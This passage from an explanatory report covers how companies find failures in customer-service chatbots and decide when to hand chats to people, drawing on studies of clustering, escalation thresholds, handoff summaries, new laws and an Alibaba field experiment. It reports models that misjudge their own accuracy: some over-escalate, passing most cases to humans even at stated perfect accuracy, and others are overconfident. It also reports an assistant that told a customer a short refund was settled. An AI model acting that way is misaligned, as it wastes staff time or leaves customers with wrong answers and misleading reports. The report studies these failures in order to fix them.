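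Oracle's system also uses the same two scores to decide when to make repairs. It looks for clusters to split in any service group whose Davies-Bouldin index is above 0.5 or whose silhouette score is below 0.5. Data services and "others" were already over the Davies-Bouldin limit at the start, and they had the most splits, with 15 and 11. The study attributes the splits in data services to a growing range of database and AI products, which may also have contributed. Good scores over 90 days show that the repairs maintained the scores, but customers' problems might still be in the wrong groups.

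Merging has a similar problem. The average silhouette score rose from 0.63 to 0.70 after the merges, but combining two clusters whose centers nearly coincide tends to raise the score whether or not the merge was right, because it removes a close neighbor.

People did check other parts of the system. Two experts labeled concerns in 150 chat segments, and the model's output matched their labels fairly well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.84. A review of 600 concerns found about 7.7% in the wrong service group. But nobody compared the clusters with groups made by people, and Pattnayak and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on internal scores and reading examples. They have released 10,000 artificial chats that imitate the real ones, which others could use to calculate the scores before and after UMAP.

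### Customers' concerns and the assistant's mistakes

Even perfect clusters of this kind wouldn't reveal the refund fault, because the system groups conversations by what customers needed help with. Customers aren't asking about deadlines more often, and their questions haven't changed, so the cluster containing the boots customer's question wouldn't grow or split.

Merging the two refund clusters shows the same limit. A missing refund and a late one may feel like the same problem to a customer waiting for money. A team looking for causes would want to keep them separate, because the company may have failed to send the first, while a slow bank may have delayed the second.

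The retailer could still use most of Oracle's method by giving it diagnoses of the assistant's errors instead of customers' concerns. The shortlist, the pool and the rules for splitting and merging would work the same way. The prompts would need to change, since the merge prompt is worded as a question about whether users are describing the same problem.

### Comparing clusters with expert categories

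If specialists have already sorted some failures into categories by hand, the company can check how well the clusters match those categories. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) did this for robots working in kitchens in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*. Experts had defined eight kinds of failure in recordings of the robots. A language model generated an explanation of each failure and grouped the explanations. A model then rated how similar each cluster was to each expert category, from 0 to 1.

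Two averages summarize those ratings. Cluster precision takes the best match for each cluster, and taxonomy coverage takes the best match for each expert category. An invented example with two clusters and three categories shows the difference:

| | Outdated document | Repeated question | Wrong payment status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Cluster 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Cluster precision is (0.9 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.9, because both clusters closely match a category on the experts' list. Taxonomy coverage is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.7, because neither cluster closely matches the third category.

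A single run on the robot failures averaged 0.82 for precision and 0.90 for coverage. Gupta and colleagues then had the model produce several groupings from differently worded instructions and combine them into one, which raised the figures to 0.92 and 1.00. BERTopic, a widely used clustering tool, scored 0.79 and 0.63 on the same explanations.

These two measures compare descriptions, so a cluster with a good name can score well even if many of its records belong elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues separately tested how accurately individual failures were sorted. A language model that read the category descriptions reached an F1 score of about 86%, against 32% for software that picked the closest embedding. This supports Oracle's decision to have a model confirm each match, although the test used robot failures, which are very different from support chats.

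Expert categories are less helpful for new faults. Before the retailer changed its refund period, nobody would have listed "gives the old 30-day limit" as a kind of failure. A cluster of these failures would therefore lower cluster precision, even though it is the one the team most needs to see.

### Stability, shuffled data and blind reading

A cluster that appears in only one run is probably an accident of the settings. UMAP and k-means both involve random choices, and the summarizing model may word things differently each time. The team can therefore repeat the process and measure how far the clusters overlap:

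overlap = conversations in both clusters / conversations in either cluster

If the refund cluster has 16 conversations in one run, the closest cluster in the next run has 20, and 14 conversations are in both, the overlap is 14 / (16 + 20 − 14), or about 64%. The same calculation can help preserve trend lines. When the team re-clusters old conversations along with new ones, a new cluster can keep an old cluster's name if it contains most of the old cluster's conversations.

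A stable cluster may still be meaningless, because the software can repeat the same mistake. Contreras tested her khipu clusters by shuffling each measurement among the khipus, which kept the individual values but destroyed any real relationship between measurements. She ran the whole process on 1,000 shuffled datasets. The shuffled data had an average silhouette score of 0.26 on the original measurements, higher than the real data's 0.06.

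The khipu clusters turned out to reflect how catalogers had recorded the twist of the cords, or whether they had recorded it at all. Support data could easily produce similar false groups. If the retailer changes its summarizing prompt mid-month, summaries from before and after the change may form separate clusters just because they are worded differently. Checking each cluster for an unusual share of one software version, language or contact channel should reveal such groups.

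People also need to read some of the conversations, preferably without seeing the cluster's name, because a name like "wrong refund deadline" makes it easy to see that mistake in conversations that don't contain it. In one simple test, a reader gets five conversations, four from one cluster and one from another, and tries to pick the odd one out. A reader who guessed would be right 20% of the time. For the refund cluster, the odd one should also be about a refund but involve a different mistake, because otherwise the reader could pick it out by topic alone.

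Language models may be able to do part of this reading. *Dial-In LLM* (Hong, Ng and colleagues, 2024) used more than 100,000 Chinese customer-service calls, from which people had built 1,507 clusters of customer and agent statements. Models trained for the task agreed with people more than 95% of the time on whether a cluster was coherent. The study used one model to help form clusters and a different one to grade the final result, so that the first didn't evaluate its own output. But these clusters, like Oracle's, describe what people said, and it is harder to judge whether an assistant made the same mistake in ten chats.

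### Whether a repair shrinks the cluster

The most convincing evidence that a cluster has a common cause is that it shrinks when someone removes the cause. Gupta and colleagues tried something similar with a robot that moved around offices. Its collisions clustered around hazards such as blank walls and thin objects, so they collected 40,000 extra training examples from places like those. The failure rate fell from 46% to 18%, compared with a fall to 34% when the same number of examples came from all over the environment. So 12 of the 28 percentage points could have come from extra data of any kind, rather than from targeting the clusters.

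The retailer also needs to compare the refund cluster with the others. An editor might delete the old help article, for example. If the refund cluster then drops from 16 flagged conversations a day to almost none while the other clusters stay about the same size, the article was very probably causing the failures. If every cluster shrinks, the detector may have changed or fewer customers may have written in. If the refund cluster falls only to six a day, a second document may contain the old limit, or the cluster may have combined two faults. A reviewer would have to read the remaining traces to find out.

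## Deciding when to pass a live conversation to a person

Deleting the old help article protects later customers, but for those chatting now, the live loop checks at each turn whether the assistant should continue or a specialist should take over. Some customers leave with wrong answers if it transfers too few, while too many transfers keep specialists busy with easy questions and make people with real problems wait.

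Companies can combine several triggers:

- The customer asks for a person.
- The company reserves the topic for staff, as it might with suspected fraud or a legal threat.
- The assistant lacks evidence or permission, for example because the search found no document or the customer wants a refund that only staff can pay.
- The assistant's answer is too likely to be wrong.
- The customer is upset or keeps repeating the same question.

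Software can check fairly easily for a reserved topic or a missing permission, but it has to estimate the customer's mood and the chance of a wrong answer, and either estimate can be far off. Alibaba's software looked for both technical and emotional signs of trouble. None of these triggers would pass the invented retailer's boots customer to a person, because the customer is content and the answer matches a document.

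### The cost of a mistake and the cost of a transfer

A simple rule for the fourth trigger compares two costs. Let p be the chance that the assistant's answer is right. If it answers, the expected cost is:

(1 − p) × cost of an error

A transfer has a fixed cost, mostly the specialist's time. It is the cheaper choice when that cost is less than (1 − p) × cost of an error, which rearranges to:

p < 1 − (cost of a transfer / cost of an error)

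Suppose a transfer costs the retailer $6 and a wrong answer costs it $30 in refunds, repeat contacts and lost business. The assistant should then answer only when its chance of being right is above 1 − 6/30, or 80%. At 90%, the expected cost of answering is $3, which is less than the cost of a transfer. At 70%, it is $9, so a transfer is cheaper.

This version assumes that the specialist is always right. If specialists make a mistake 5% of the time, and each mistake also costs $30, a transfer costs an average of $6 + 0.05 × $30 = $7.50. The threshold then falls to 1 − 7.5/30, or 75%.

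The same figures can be used to judge whether a detector is good enough to trigger transfers. If all 400 of the retailer's bad conversations end without a transfer, they cost $12,000 a day. Transferring all 10,000 customers would cost $60,000 in staff time, and the specialists would get 500 of the conversations wrong. If the detector with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate worked equally well before the assistant's mistake reached the customer, transferring the 800 conversations it flagged would cost $6,000, at $7.50 each for staff time and specialists' errors. The 80 bad conversations it missed would cost another $2,400. The total of $8,400 is $3,600 less than the cost of making no transfers, even though three in five of the transfers would be unnecessary.

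Using the detector for wrong refund deadlines to trigger transfers would cost more than it saves. Only 3% of its flags are correct, so each $7.50 transfer would prevent an average of about 93 cents' worth of harm from wrong deadlines.

The threshold should vary by question because some errors cost more than others. If a wrong answer about an expensive item costs $200, the threshold with perfect specialists is 97%. If a wrong answer about opening hours costs less than the $6 cost of a transfer, the assistant should never transfer that question because of low confidence. Transfers also cost more when the queue is long, since everyone behind the new arrival waits longer. If that raises the cost of a transfer to $12, the threshold for a $30 error drops to 60%.

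The hardest number to estimate is p. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that the threshold above gives the lowest expected cost when the model's estimate of p is accurate, and that the cost rises as the estimate becomes more biased. An assistant that overestimates p by 10 percentage points would in effect use a threshold of 70% instead of 80%. It would answer a question it had a 72% chance of getting right, at an expected cost of $8.40, when a transfer would have cost $6. An assistant that underestimates p by 10 points would transfer a question it had an 88% chance of getting right, and the retailer would pay $6 to avoid an expected cost of $3.60.

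### Eight models with different habits

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also measured when language models choose to hand a decision to a person. They tested eight models on records of real decisions and outcomes, none of them customer-service conversations. The models predicted whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether people rated a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a human.

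To separate each model's caution from its view of its own ability, the researchers gave it a hint about how accurate a prediction would be. One hint said that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The researchers varied the accuracy in the hint and fitted a line to find each model's implicit threshold, which is the stated accuracy at which it transferred half its cases.

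| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would pass more than half its cases to a person even if the hint stated perfect accuracy. Nobody told the models at this stage what a mistake or a transfer would cost, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that installs a model without testing it gets whatever threshold the model already has. With the retailer's costs, GPT-5-mini's threshold would allow answers with an expected cost of $14 when a transfer costs $6.

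A model's size didn't predict its threshold. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. None of the eight models is among today's strongest, and these results give little basis for predicting how a newer one would behave.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hint and used how often each model transferred cases to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 pairings (66%) of a model with a type of case. The models' average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. These self-estimates are rough because some models' transfer rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

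An average can also hide errors in opposite directions. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy was 80%, close to the actual 78%, but its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on some loan cases and as much as 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. A retailer should therefore check calibration separately for refunds, deliveries and other topics.

The next test told the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as a transfer, which makes 75% the right threshold. The table shows how often two of them made the cheaper choice:

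| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

GPT-5-mini gained 11 points when it was told the costs without extra reasoning, so the claim in the paper's introduction that this has no effect is roughly true only of Qwen3.5-9B. Both models did best with the stated costs and extra reasoning together, presumably because they had to work out the threshold from the costs.

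Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked even better. The examples showed Qwen3.5-9B how to read the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of a mistake and compare it with the cost of a transfer. The model then made the right choice almost every time, even on the film task, which it had not been trained on.

But the hint had supplied the accuracy, p, so the model only had to do the arithmetic. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and its share of correct choices fell to about 84% across a range of costs. When an error cost four times as much as a transfer, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

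The retailer could supply a hint of its own, such as the share of past refund answers that reviewers marked correct. This might work well for lasting weaknesses, but it would not catch the refund fault, which affects only 20 of the day's 500 refund conversations. If 96% of refund answers were correct before the fault, the fault lowers that to 92%, and under the rule the assistant would still answer.

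### Early alarms and accurate alarms

A transfer rule can also use the conversation itself as evidence. Waiting longer provides more evidence but leaves less time for a specialist to help. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, studied this tradeoff at the software company Intuit. Their data included 24,128 customer-support chats, about half of which ended without a solution. A typical chat had 53 messages. The sample chat they print seems to be with a human support worker, so the results may not apply to conversations with a chatbot.

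The first step was to find where signs of failure appear. Three language models read 100 failed conversations from each of five datasets and rated every message for its relevance to the failure. In the support chats, only 4.7% of messages got a high rating, and the first of these came on average 73% of the way through. A human annotator who rated 50 conversations from the five datasets found a similar pattern. The raters already knew how each conversation ended, so the signs would probably be even harder for an alarm to detect during a live conversation.

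Some failures give almost no warning. In one example from a dataset of appointment bookings, the customer and the system agree on the device and the repair, but the booking fails at the last step because the time the customer wants is not available.

Baidya and colleagues' alarm has two parts, one to estimate the risk of failure and one to decide when to act on it. The simplest way to train the first part is to take every partial conversation and label it with the final result. But this puts the label "failed" on an exchange of greetings if the chat goes wrong an hour later. They therefore added a method that learns which messages matter, using only the final result of each conversation:

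risk for the whole conversation = Σₖ wₖ × sₖ

Here sₖ is a risk score for message k, wₖ is that message's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Training adjusts the scores and weights until the total predicts which conversations failed, so routine messages tend to end up with little weight. The full set of weights is available only once a conversation is over, so during live conversations another small network estimates each weight from the messages so far. The system combines the ten strongest contributions with the simple prediction to estimate the chance of failure.

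The second part decides after each message whether to raise an alarm or wait. It learns by trial and error, with penalties for mistakes and for delay. The company balances the two penalties by choosing a number, α, between 0 and 1. The penalty is α for a wrong final decision and (1 − α)/T for each message spent waiting, where T is a standard conversation length.

In an invented case with T = 50 and α = 0.9, waiting for ten more messages adds a penalty of 0.02, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a mistake by more than about 2 percentage points. If α is 0.5, the wait must lower that chance by more than 20 points. The company can change α without retraining the system, perhaps to require more certainty when specialists are busy.

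On the support chats, the full system was about as accurate as the best language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which estimated the chance of failure after every message. At their most accurate settings, their accuracy was 87.4% and 87.2%. The full system scored slightly higher on a measure that combines accuracy with how early alarms are raised (0.734 against 0.710). A version that used only the weighted evidence was 89.0% accurate, but it raised alarms so late that its combined score was 0.574.

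GPT-5.2 and the small system differed more in cost and speed. A check by GPT-5.2 cost about 2 cents and took 3.6 seconds, while one by the small system cost less than a thousandth of a cent and took about a thirtieth of a second. If the retailer's 10,000 daily conversations had ten messages each, checking every message would cost about $2,000 a day with GPT-5.2 and 75 cents with the small system. The retailer would also need past conversations with known results to train the small system, though perhaps not many, since 813 were enough for good results on another of the datasets, made up of chats asking for charity donations. It might also have to retrain the system after changing its assistant.

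When few conversations fail, even an alarm with 87% accuracy can flag mostly good ones. Suppose the alarm caught 87% of the retailer's bad conversations and wrongly flagged 13% of the good ones. It would flag about 1,600 conversations a day, of which 22% would be bad and 78% would go fine without help. That 78% is just under the 80% threshold calculated above for perfect specialists, so transferring the flagged customers to them would be barely worthwhile. It would not be worthwhile with specialists who err 5% of the time, for whom the threshold is 75%.

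Baidya and colleagues tested whether alarms were correct and early, but not whether acting on them helped. Such alarms are also trained on recorded results, so if the company's records count the boots conversation as resolved, the alarm will learn to treat similar conversations as safe.

### Fixed rules and counters

Because models differ so much in when they hand over, many companies will want ordinary program code to have the final say. In the workflow that Wu and colleagues built, for instance, the model can propose a transfer but code decides whether it happens. The retailer might use rules like these after each customer message:

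1. If the customer has asked for a person, transfer.
2. If the topic is on the reserved list, transfer.
3. If the assistant has already asked two clarifying questions and needs another, transfer.
4. If the customer has raised the same unsolved problem three times, transfer.
5. If the estimated chance of a right answer is below the threshold, transfer.
6. Otherwise, let the assistant answer.

Counters help because a model may not take earlier turns into account. In the invented kettle conversation, the assistant asked again for an order number the customer had already given. Each question looks reasonable by itself, but a counter would stop the assistant from asking a third time.

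Elapsed time can also trigger a transfer to a person. Companies can set Salesforce's Agentforce to offer one after a fixed period without a solution, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*. Such a rule is easy to explain to staff and customers, but it may apply even when a long conversation is going well.

Code is also more consistent than a large model making the whole decision. In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) ran several models five times on the same conversations with a financial assistant, asking which items on the screen the user meant. GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once on 37% of the conversations. When two smaller models answered narrow questions and code combined the results, the answers changed on only 5% to 7%. If a single judgment by a large model decides whether to transfer a customer, the customer could reach a person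 on one attempt and not on the next.

There is little direct evidence that counters improve transfers. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) proposes rules that hand a task to a person if an AI system repeats the same tool call, say, three times, takes too long or faces a task that is too complex. In a test of a prototype, 83.6% of 517 runs succeeded with the rules and 75.8% of 512 runs succeeded without them. Transfers can't explain this gain of about 40 successful runs, which Xu credits to the monitoring, because only three runs led to a transfer and only one of those counted as a success. The runs also averaged about a tenth of a millisecond or less, which is far too short for a call to a language model or help from a person.

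A counter also depends on how well the software judges which messages to count. Mazza and Levi use a rule that a conversation should go to a person once the customer has made the same unsolved request three times, regardless of wording. A message doesn't count if it adds a requirement, a new question or information that changes the situation.

In the paper's example, a customer whose blender hasn't arrived asks for a refund. The customer then checks the tracking page, sees that somebody signed for the parcel, and asks again. After checking with the neighbors, the customer asks a third time. The second request doesn't count under the paper's rule, because the signature changed the problem from a lost parcel to a disputed delivery.

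An early version of their own program would have wrongly called for a transfer. A language model judged whether the customer had made the request three times, and the code only compared that judgment with what the assistant had done. A rule written in code isn't objective if it still depends on a model's judgment of the facts. A retailer might reasonably prefer a cruder rule here, since the blender customer would probably have liked to talk to a person by the third message anyway.

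### Counting both kinds of wrong transfer

A transfer decision can go wrong in two ways, because the assistant can keep a customer it should have passed on or pass on a customer it could have helped. Mazza and Levi built a test set of 286 support conversations that covers both:

| | Assistant transferred | Assistant didn't transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer needed | 74 | 69 |
| Transfer not needed | 70 | 73 |

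The four groups are nearly equal by design, so they can't be used to estimate how often real assistants get transfers wrong. The test is for software that audits finished conversations. The software has to identify whether the assistant's last reply was the right decision, and guessing would be right about half the time.

With plain instructions, small models did little better than that. Mazza and Levi's tool, SCOPE, turns a written policy into narrow questions for a small model, plus code that combines the answers. A stronger model writes the questions, looks for cases where the program departs from the policy, and revises it. They compared SCOPE with AFlow, an existing tool that searches for a good sequence of model calls and, unlike SCOPE, lets the model reason along the way:

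| Small model | Plain instructions | SCOPE | AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 56% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 89% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69% | 95% | 87% |

SCOPE had the best average across the study's four tasks, but AFlow beat it on this one with two of the three models. Both results suggest that breaking the policy into steps helps a good deal. A large reasoning model may not need those steps, since GPT-5.5 scored 89% with the policy alone, though Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 78%. Mazza and Levi estimate that running a SCOPE program on a cheap model would cost about 46 times less than running Gemini.

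A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of mistake is more common. Suppose the retailer's assistant handles 10,000 conversations in a day and transfers 600 of them to a person. Reviewers decide that 350 of those transfers were needed and that the assistant should have transferred another 150 customers. It made the right decision in 96% of conversations, but it failed to transfer 30% of the 500 customers who needed a person, and 42% of its transfers were unnecessary.

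If specialists are always right, each missed transfer wastes $24, because the error costs $30 and a $6 transfer would have prevented it. The 150 missed transfers cost $3,600, and the 250 unnecessary ones cost $1,500. This retailer should probably make its assistant more willing to transfer. The deflection rate wouldn't reveal this problem, since it would be 94% whether or not the 600 transfers went to the right customers.

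All these figures depend on the definition of "needed". An auditor using the three-request rule might mark the transfer of the man who remembered "14 days" as unnecessary, because his objection added new information and he asked for a person soon afterward. The transfer was right if the rule is to transfer every customer who asks for a person.

Timing needs its own measure, because a test that scores only the last reply gives full marks to an assistant that transfers a customer ten turns too late. The retailer could also count the turns between when a transfer became necessary and when it happened.

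### Laws that give customers a right to a person

From January 1, 2027, a California law will require large companies to try to connect customers to a person when they ask. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Assembly Bill 1609, on September 28, 2026, PYMNTS reports. It covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue that serve customers in the state. During business hours, they must offer a simple way to leave the automated system and ask for a person, according to the National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access*. The company must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or arrange an appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep each hold to 15 minutes and the total wait to an hour.

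A company that misses these times has not necessarily broken the law. Having reasonable procedures designed to meet them counts as good faith, and the law excuses delays caused by emergencies or system failures. Only public prosecutors can enforce it directly, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for later ones. The National Law Review warns that customers may still be able to sue under California's unfair competition law. Hospitals and credit bureaus are exempt, according to PYMNTS, and a company that had no phone line at the start of 2026 doesn't have to add one.

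The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, arguing that a fixed time limit would push staff to end calls early to reach the next customer. That could happen, especially if an assistant that transfers too readily has already filled the queue with easy questions. Under this law, unnecessary transfers not only take up staff time but can also delay customers who have a right to a person.

Rules that New York City's consumer protection department proposed on October 20, 2026 would apply more widely, covering older phone menus as well as AI chatbots, according to the National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*. Companies would have to let customers reach a person in a single step, such as pressing a button or giving a voice command. Customers would not have to explain why, according to Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles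 sin salida”* (2026). If nobody was free or the wait was unreasonably long, the company would have to tell them how else to get help, for example by phone or email.

If a company used an automated system without offering these routes, the law would presume that it had acted deceptively unless the company proved otherwise. Fines would start at $525 and rise to $3,500 for a third violation within two years. Companies would also have to keep records of these conversations for at least three years, so the retailer could no longer delete its New York traces after 30 days.

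The proposal would also bar a company from advertising customer service while "repeatedly and unreasonably" giving irrelevant or erroneous information, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). A refund fault that misled 20 customers a day for weeks might be covered, but it might not count as "repeatedly" if each customer got only one wrong answer. A New York business group similarly asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had really solved a customer's problem.

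The rules are not yet final, and sources disagree on their timetable and scope. The National Law Review gives November 19, 2026, as the date of the public hearing, while Legal 500 gives December 18 for both the hearing and the comment deadline. Infobae, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that the rules would not cover airlines or national banks because those come under federal authority, but the National Law Review treats whether they would cover banks as an open question.

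Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, questions whether reaching a human representative will solve a customer's problem if the company requires that person to follow a script.

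## What human specialists can repair after a transfer

A specialist needs the right knowledge and enough authority to solve the problem. If a specialist had to read the old help article to the man who remembered "14 days", they would repeat the assistant's mistake.

Skill routing sends each transferred customer to a specialist who handles their kind of problem. The software can choose by topic, language or the action needed, but choosing by the reason for the transfer often works better. Among customers asking about refunds, for example, one whose payment lookup failed needs someone with access to the payment system, while one who disputes the deadline needs someone who can make exceptions.

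Call centers distinguish between warm and cold transfers. In a warm transfer, the first employee explains the problem to the second before leaving, while in a cold transfer the second employee gets no explanation. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, surveyed customers and found that they preferred warm transfers even if they had to wait longer. Transfers from chatbots are often cold, so the customer has to explain the problem again.

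### What the specialist needs to know

A written summary can do much of the work of a warm transfer. For the man who remembered "14 days", it might look like this:

| Part of the summary | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Request | Wants to know the last day he can return his order |
| What the assistant told him | 30 days, twice, citing a help article (with its ID and version) |
| Actions taken | Looked up the order; opened no return and paid no refund |
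| Promises made | Told him a return within 30 days would be accepted |
| Reason for the transfer | He disputed the answer and asked for a person |
| Still unsettled | His order confirmation says 14 days |

Real products give human specialists shorter lists of information. Cisco's summaries for call-center staff include the reason for the contact, the reason for the transfer, and the context of the conversation. Xu would also include any partial results, the state of the task when the AI stopped, and the rule that triggered the transfer.

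The source of each answer matters because a summary can repeat the assistant's error. A busy specialist who reads only "confirmed the 30-day limit" may take that as settled, but she can check the limit if the summary includes the source article's ID and version.

The list of actions is meant to stop the specialist from paying a refund twice or waiting for one that nobody has requested. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) tested this kind of record with AI models taking over tasks from other AI models. A structured record of the task improved the receiving models' reports of completed actions by 10 percentage points. But they passed a check on the number of updates they made about 95% of the time with or without the record. A better account of what happened may not lead to better decisions about what to do next, and people may use such records differently from models.

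An example chat in the appendix to the Alibaba study shows why customers have to repeat themselves. A customer had paid 653 for a product but received a refund of only 598. The AI replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem. After the transfer, the worker asked the customer to confirm the order number, and the customer explained again that the price was 653. The worker then found that the refund request had left out a service fee, and refunded the rest. A one-line summary with the two amounts and the AI's reply could have spared the customer from explaining twice.

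### Do summaries help?

The best measurement comes from Airbnb, where software writes notes while a case is still open. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* describes a language model that reads the case after each new message or call and adds a note only if there is something new. A smaller model removes trivial notes. Staff can correct the rest, and the first model uses the corrected version from then on.

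Under Airbnb's guidelines, these notes must include the customer's problem, the solutions offered and any promised follow-up, but leave out identity checks, negotiations and details already on the next employee's screen. Human graders scored the model's notes higher than staff-written ones for completeness (0.87 against 0.62 out of 1) and accuracy (0.90 against 0.80), averaged over three languages. The model still made mistakes, particularly with French numbers (84 is literally "four twenties and four"), and a similar mistake in a refund amount could be expensive.

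Airbnb introduced the notes at some sites and compared the change in working time there with the change at other sites. Time per case fell by 3% overall, and by up to 9% in the most complex cases, which involved at least three employees. Customers' willingness to recommend the company didn't change. The sites weren't chosen at random. The comparison sites already had automatic summaries at the end of each conversation, so the notes might save more time compared with having no summary. Employees passed these cases to each other. Notes may help more when an assistant transfers the case, because the specialist can't consult the assistant as they could a colleague, but Airbnb didn't test this.

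In another experiment at Alibaba, described in *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave randomly selected chat workers an AI tool that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Workers could use, edit or ignore the drafts. On average, their chats were faster and customers rated them higher, but just as many customers came back with the same problem within three days.

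The drafts hurt the performance of workers whose earlier ratings were in the top fifth. Their ratings fell, and more of their customers contacted the company again. These workers used the drafts less than their colleagues did, so blind trust in the AI is an unlikely cause. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted the workers' routine, because these workers spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly in its later stages. A company that adds transfer summaries should therefore check the results for its strongest specialists separately.

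AI help may also be less useful after something has gone wrong. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas in which 138 service agents received AI-written reply suggestions during live chats. Wang and colleagues, citing the experiment, report that the suggestions improved speed and customer sentiment in some chats but did poorly when the agent had to make up for an earlier service failure. Many transferred customers have already experienced such a failure.

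### The Alibaba field experiment

Wang and colleagues studied what happens when people supervise an AI assistant and take over its chats. The experiment ran on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao from August 15 to 31, 2024, with 647 customer-service workers. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of them to supervise the new assistant, while the other 345 continued to handle every chat themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the assistant was introduced.

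Only 5.8% of the chats were suitable for the AI, meaning they concerned a standard problem it could solve by following the company's written procedures. The supervising workers also handled all their other chats as usual. On average, workers had about three chats open at once.

Two algorithms monitored the AI's chats. One looked for wording that suggested frustration or other negative feelings. The other checked whether the customer had changed the request or raised a kind of problem the AI couldn't handle. If either detected a high risk of failure, the system passed the chat to the supervising worker, who then had to finish it. Workers could also watch the chats on a separate screen and take over before the system transferred them.

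The researchers compared how each group's results changed after August 15. Chats suitable for the AI became about 15.5% shorter than in the comparison group (a logarithmic coefficient of −0.168), and their average rating fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. The supervising workers' other chats became 1.8% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.091 points. Across all chats, duration fell by about 3%, with no clear change in ratings.

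Retrials within seven days didn't change significantly in any of these comparisons. But they were already common, at 43% of all chats, and an analysis by the hour instead of by the day found that retrials rose by 2.5 percentage points among chats suitable for the AI. The claim that the AI resolved problems as well as people did is therefore weaker than the main results suggest.

### Results by type of transfer

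To find out where the low ratings came from, Wang and colleagues examined 11,069 chats that the AI had started under supervision. Workers took over from the AI in 65% of them. The researchers paired each chat with one that a worker in the comparison group had handled from start to finish, matching on characteristics such as the type of problem, the tone of the first message and the worker's earlier results.

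The table shows how the AI's chats differed from their matches. The durations are converted from logarithmic coefficients, which the study reports as percentages (19.1%, 40.8%, 9.5% and −64.6%).

| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Retrials, percentage points | Rating, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm transferred it for a technical reason | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4* | −0.007* |
| Algorithm transferred it for an emotional reason | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 | −0.928 |
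| Worker took over first | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2* | −0.524 |
| No transfer | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6* | −0.858 |

*Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

After a technical transfer, customers were about as satisfied as if a person had handled the whole chat, although the chat took longer. After an emotional transfer, satisfaction, chat length and repeat contacts were all worse. When workers took over a chat on their own initiative, ratings were between those for technical and emotional transfers, and repeat contacts may even have fallen.

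Customers who never reached a person (last row) gave ratings almost as low as those whom the algorithm transferred because they were upset. There were four times as many of them, so they account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall in ratings, weighting each type by its share of chats. Better transfers could repair only the other third, unless the software also began transferring some of the customers who never reached a person.

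The frustration detector evidently missed a lot of dissatisfaction. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked how the AI communicated, since they didn't return with the same problem any more often than customers in the matched chats. That is plausible, but the study didn't test a different style.

Ratings are also limited evidence for these comparisons, because customers rated only 17% of all chats. The share was 23% in the emotional group and its matches, perhaps because upset customers were keener to give one. The estimate for that group uses 446 ratings, and the estimate for workers' own takeovers uses 418. The gap of about 0.4 points between those two rating effects could be due to chance, but the gap of about 9 percentage points in retrials is much harder to explain by chance.

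### Late transfers and workers' effort

Wang and colleagues blame the poor results of emotional transfers on timing. The algorithm usually transferred these chats late, after frustration had built up, while technical transfers and workers' own takeovers came earlier. They argue that by then workers saw little hope of rescuing the conversation and put less effort into it. They compare this to learned helplessness, in which people give up after repeatedly having no control.

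The workers did behave differently after the three kinds of transfer:

| After the transfer | Technical | Emotional | Worker's own takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Worker's share of all rounds in the chat | 65% | 43% | 60% |
| Average delay before a reply | 20.0 seconds | 21.0 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Chats with a proactive worker | 58% | 44% | 57% |

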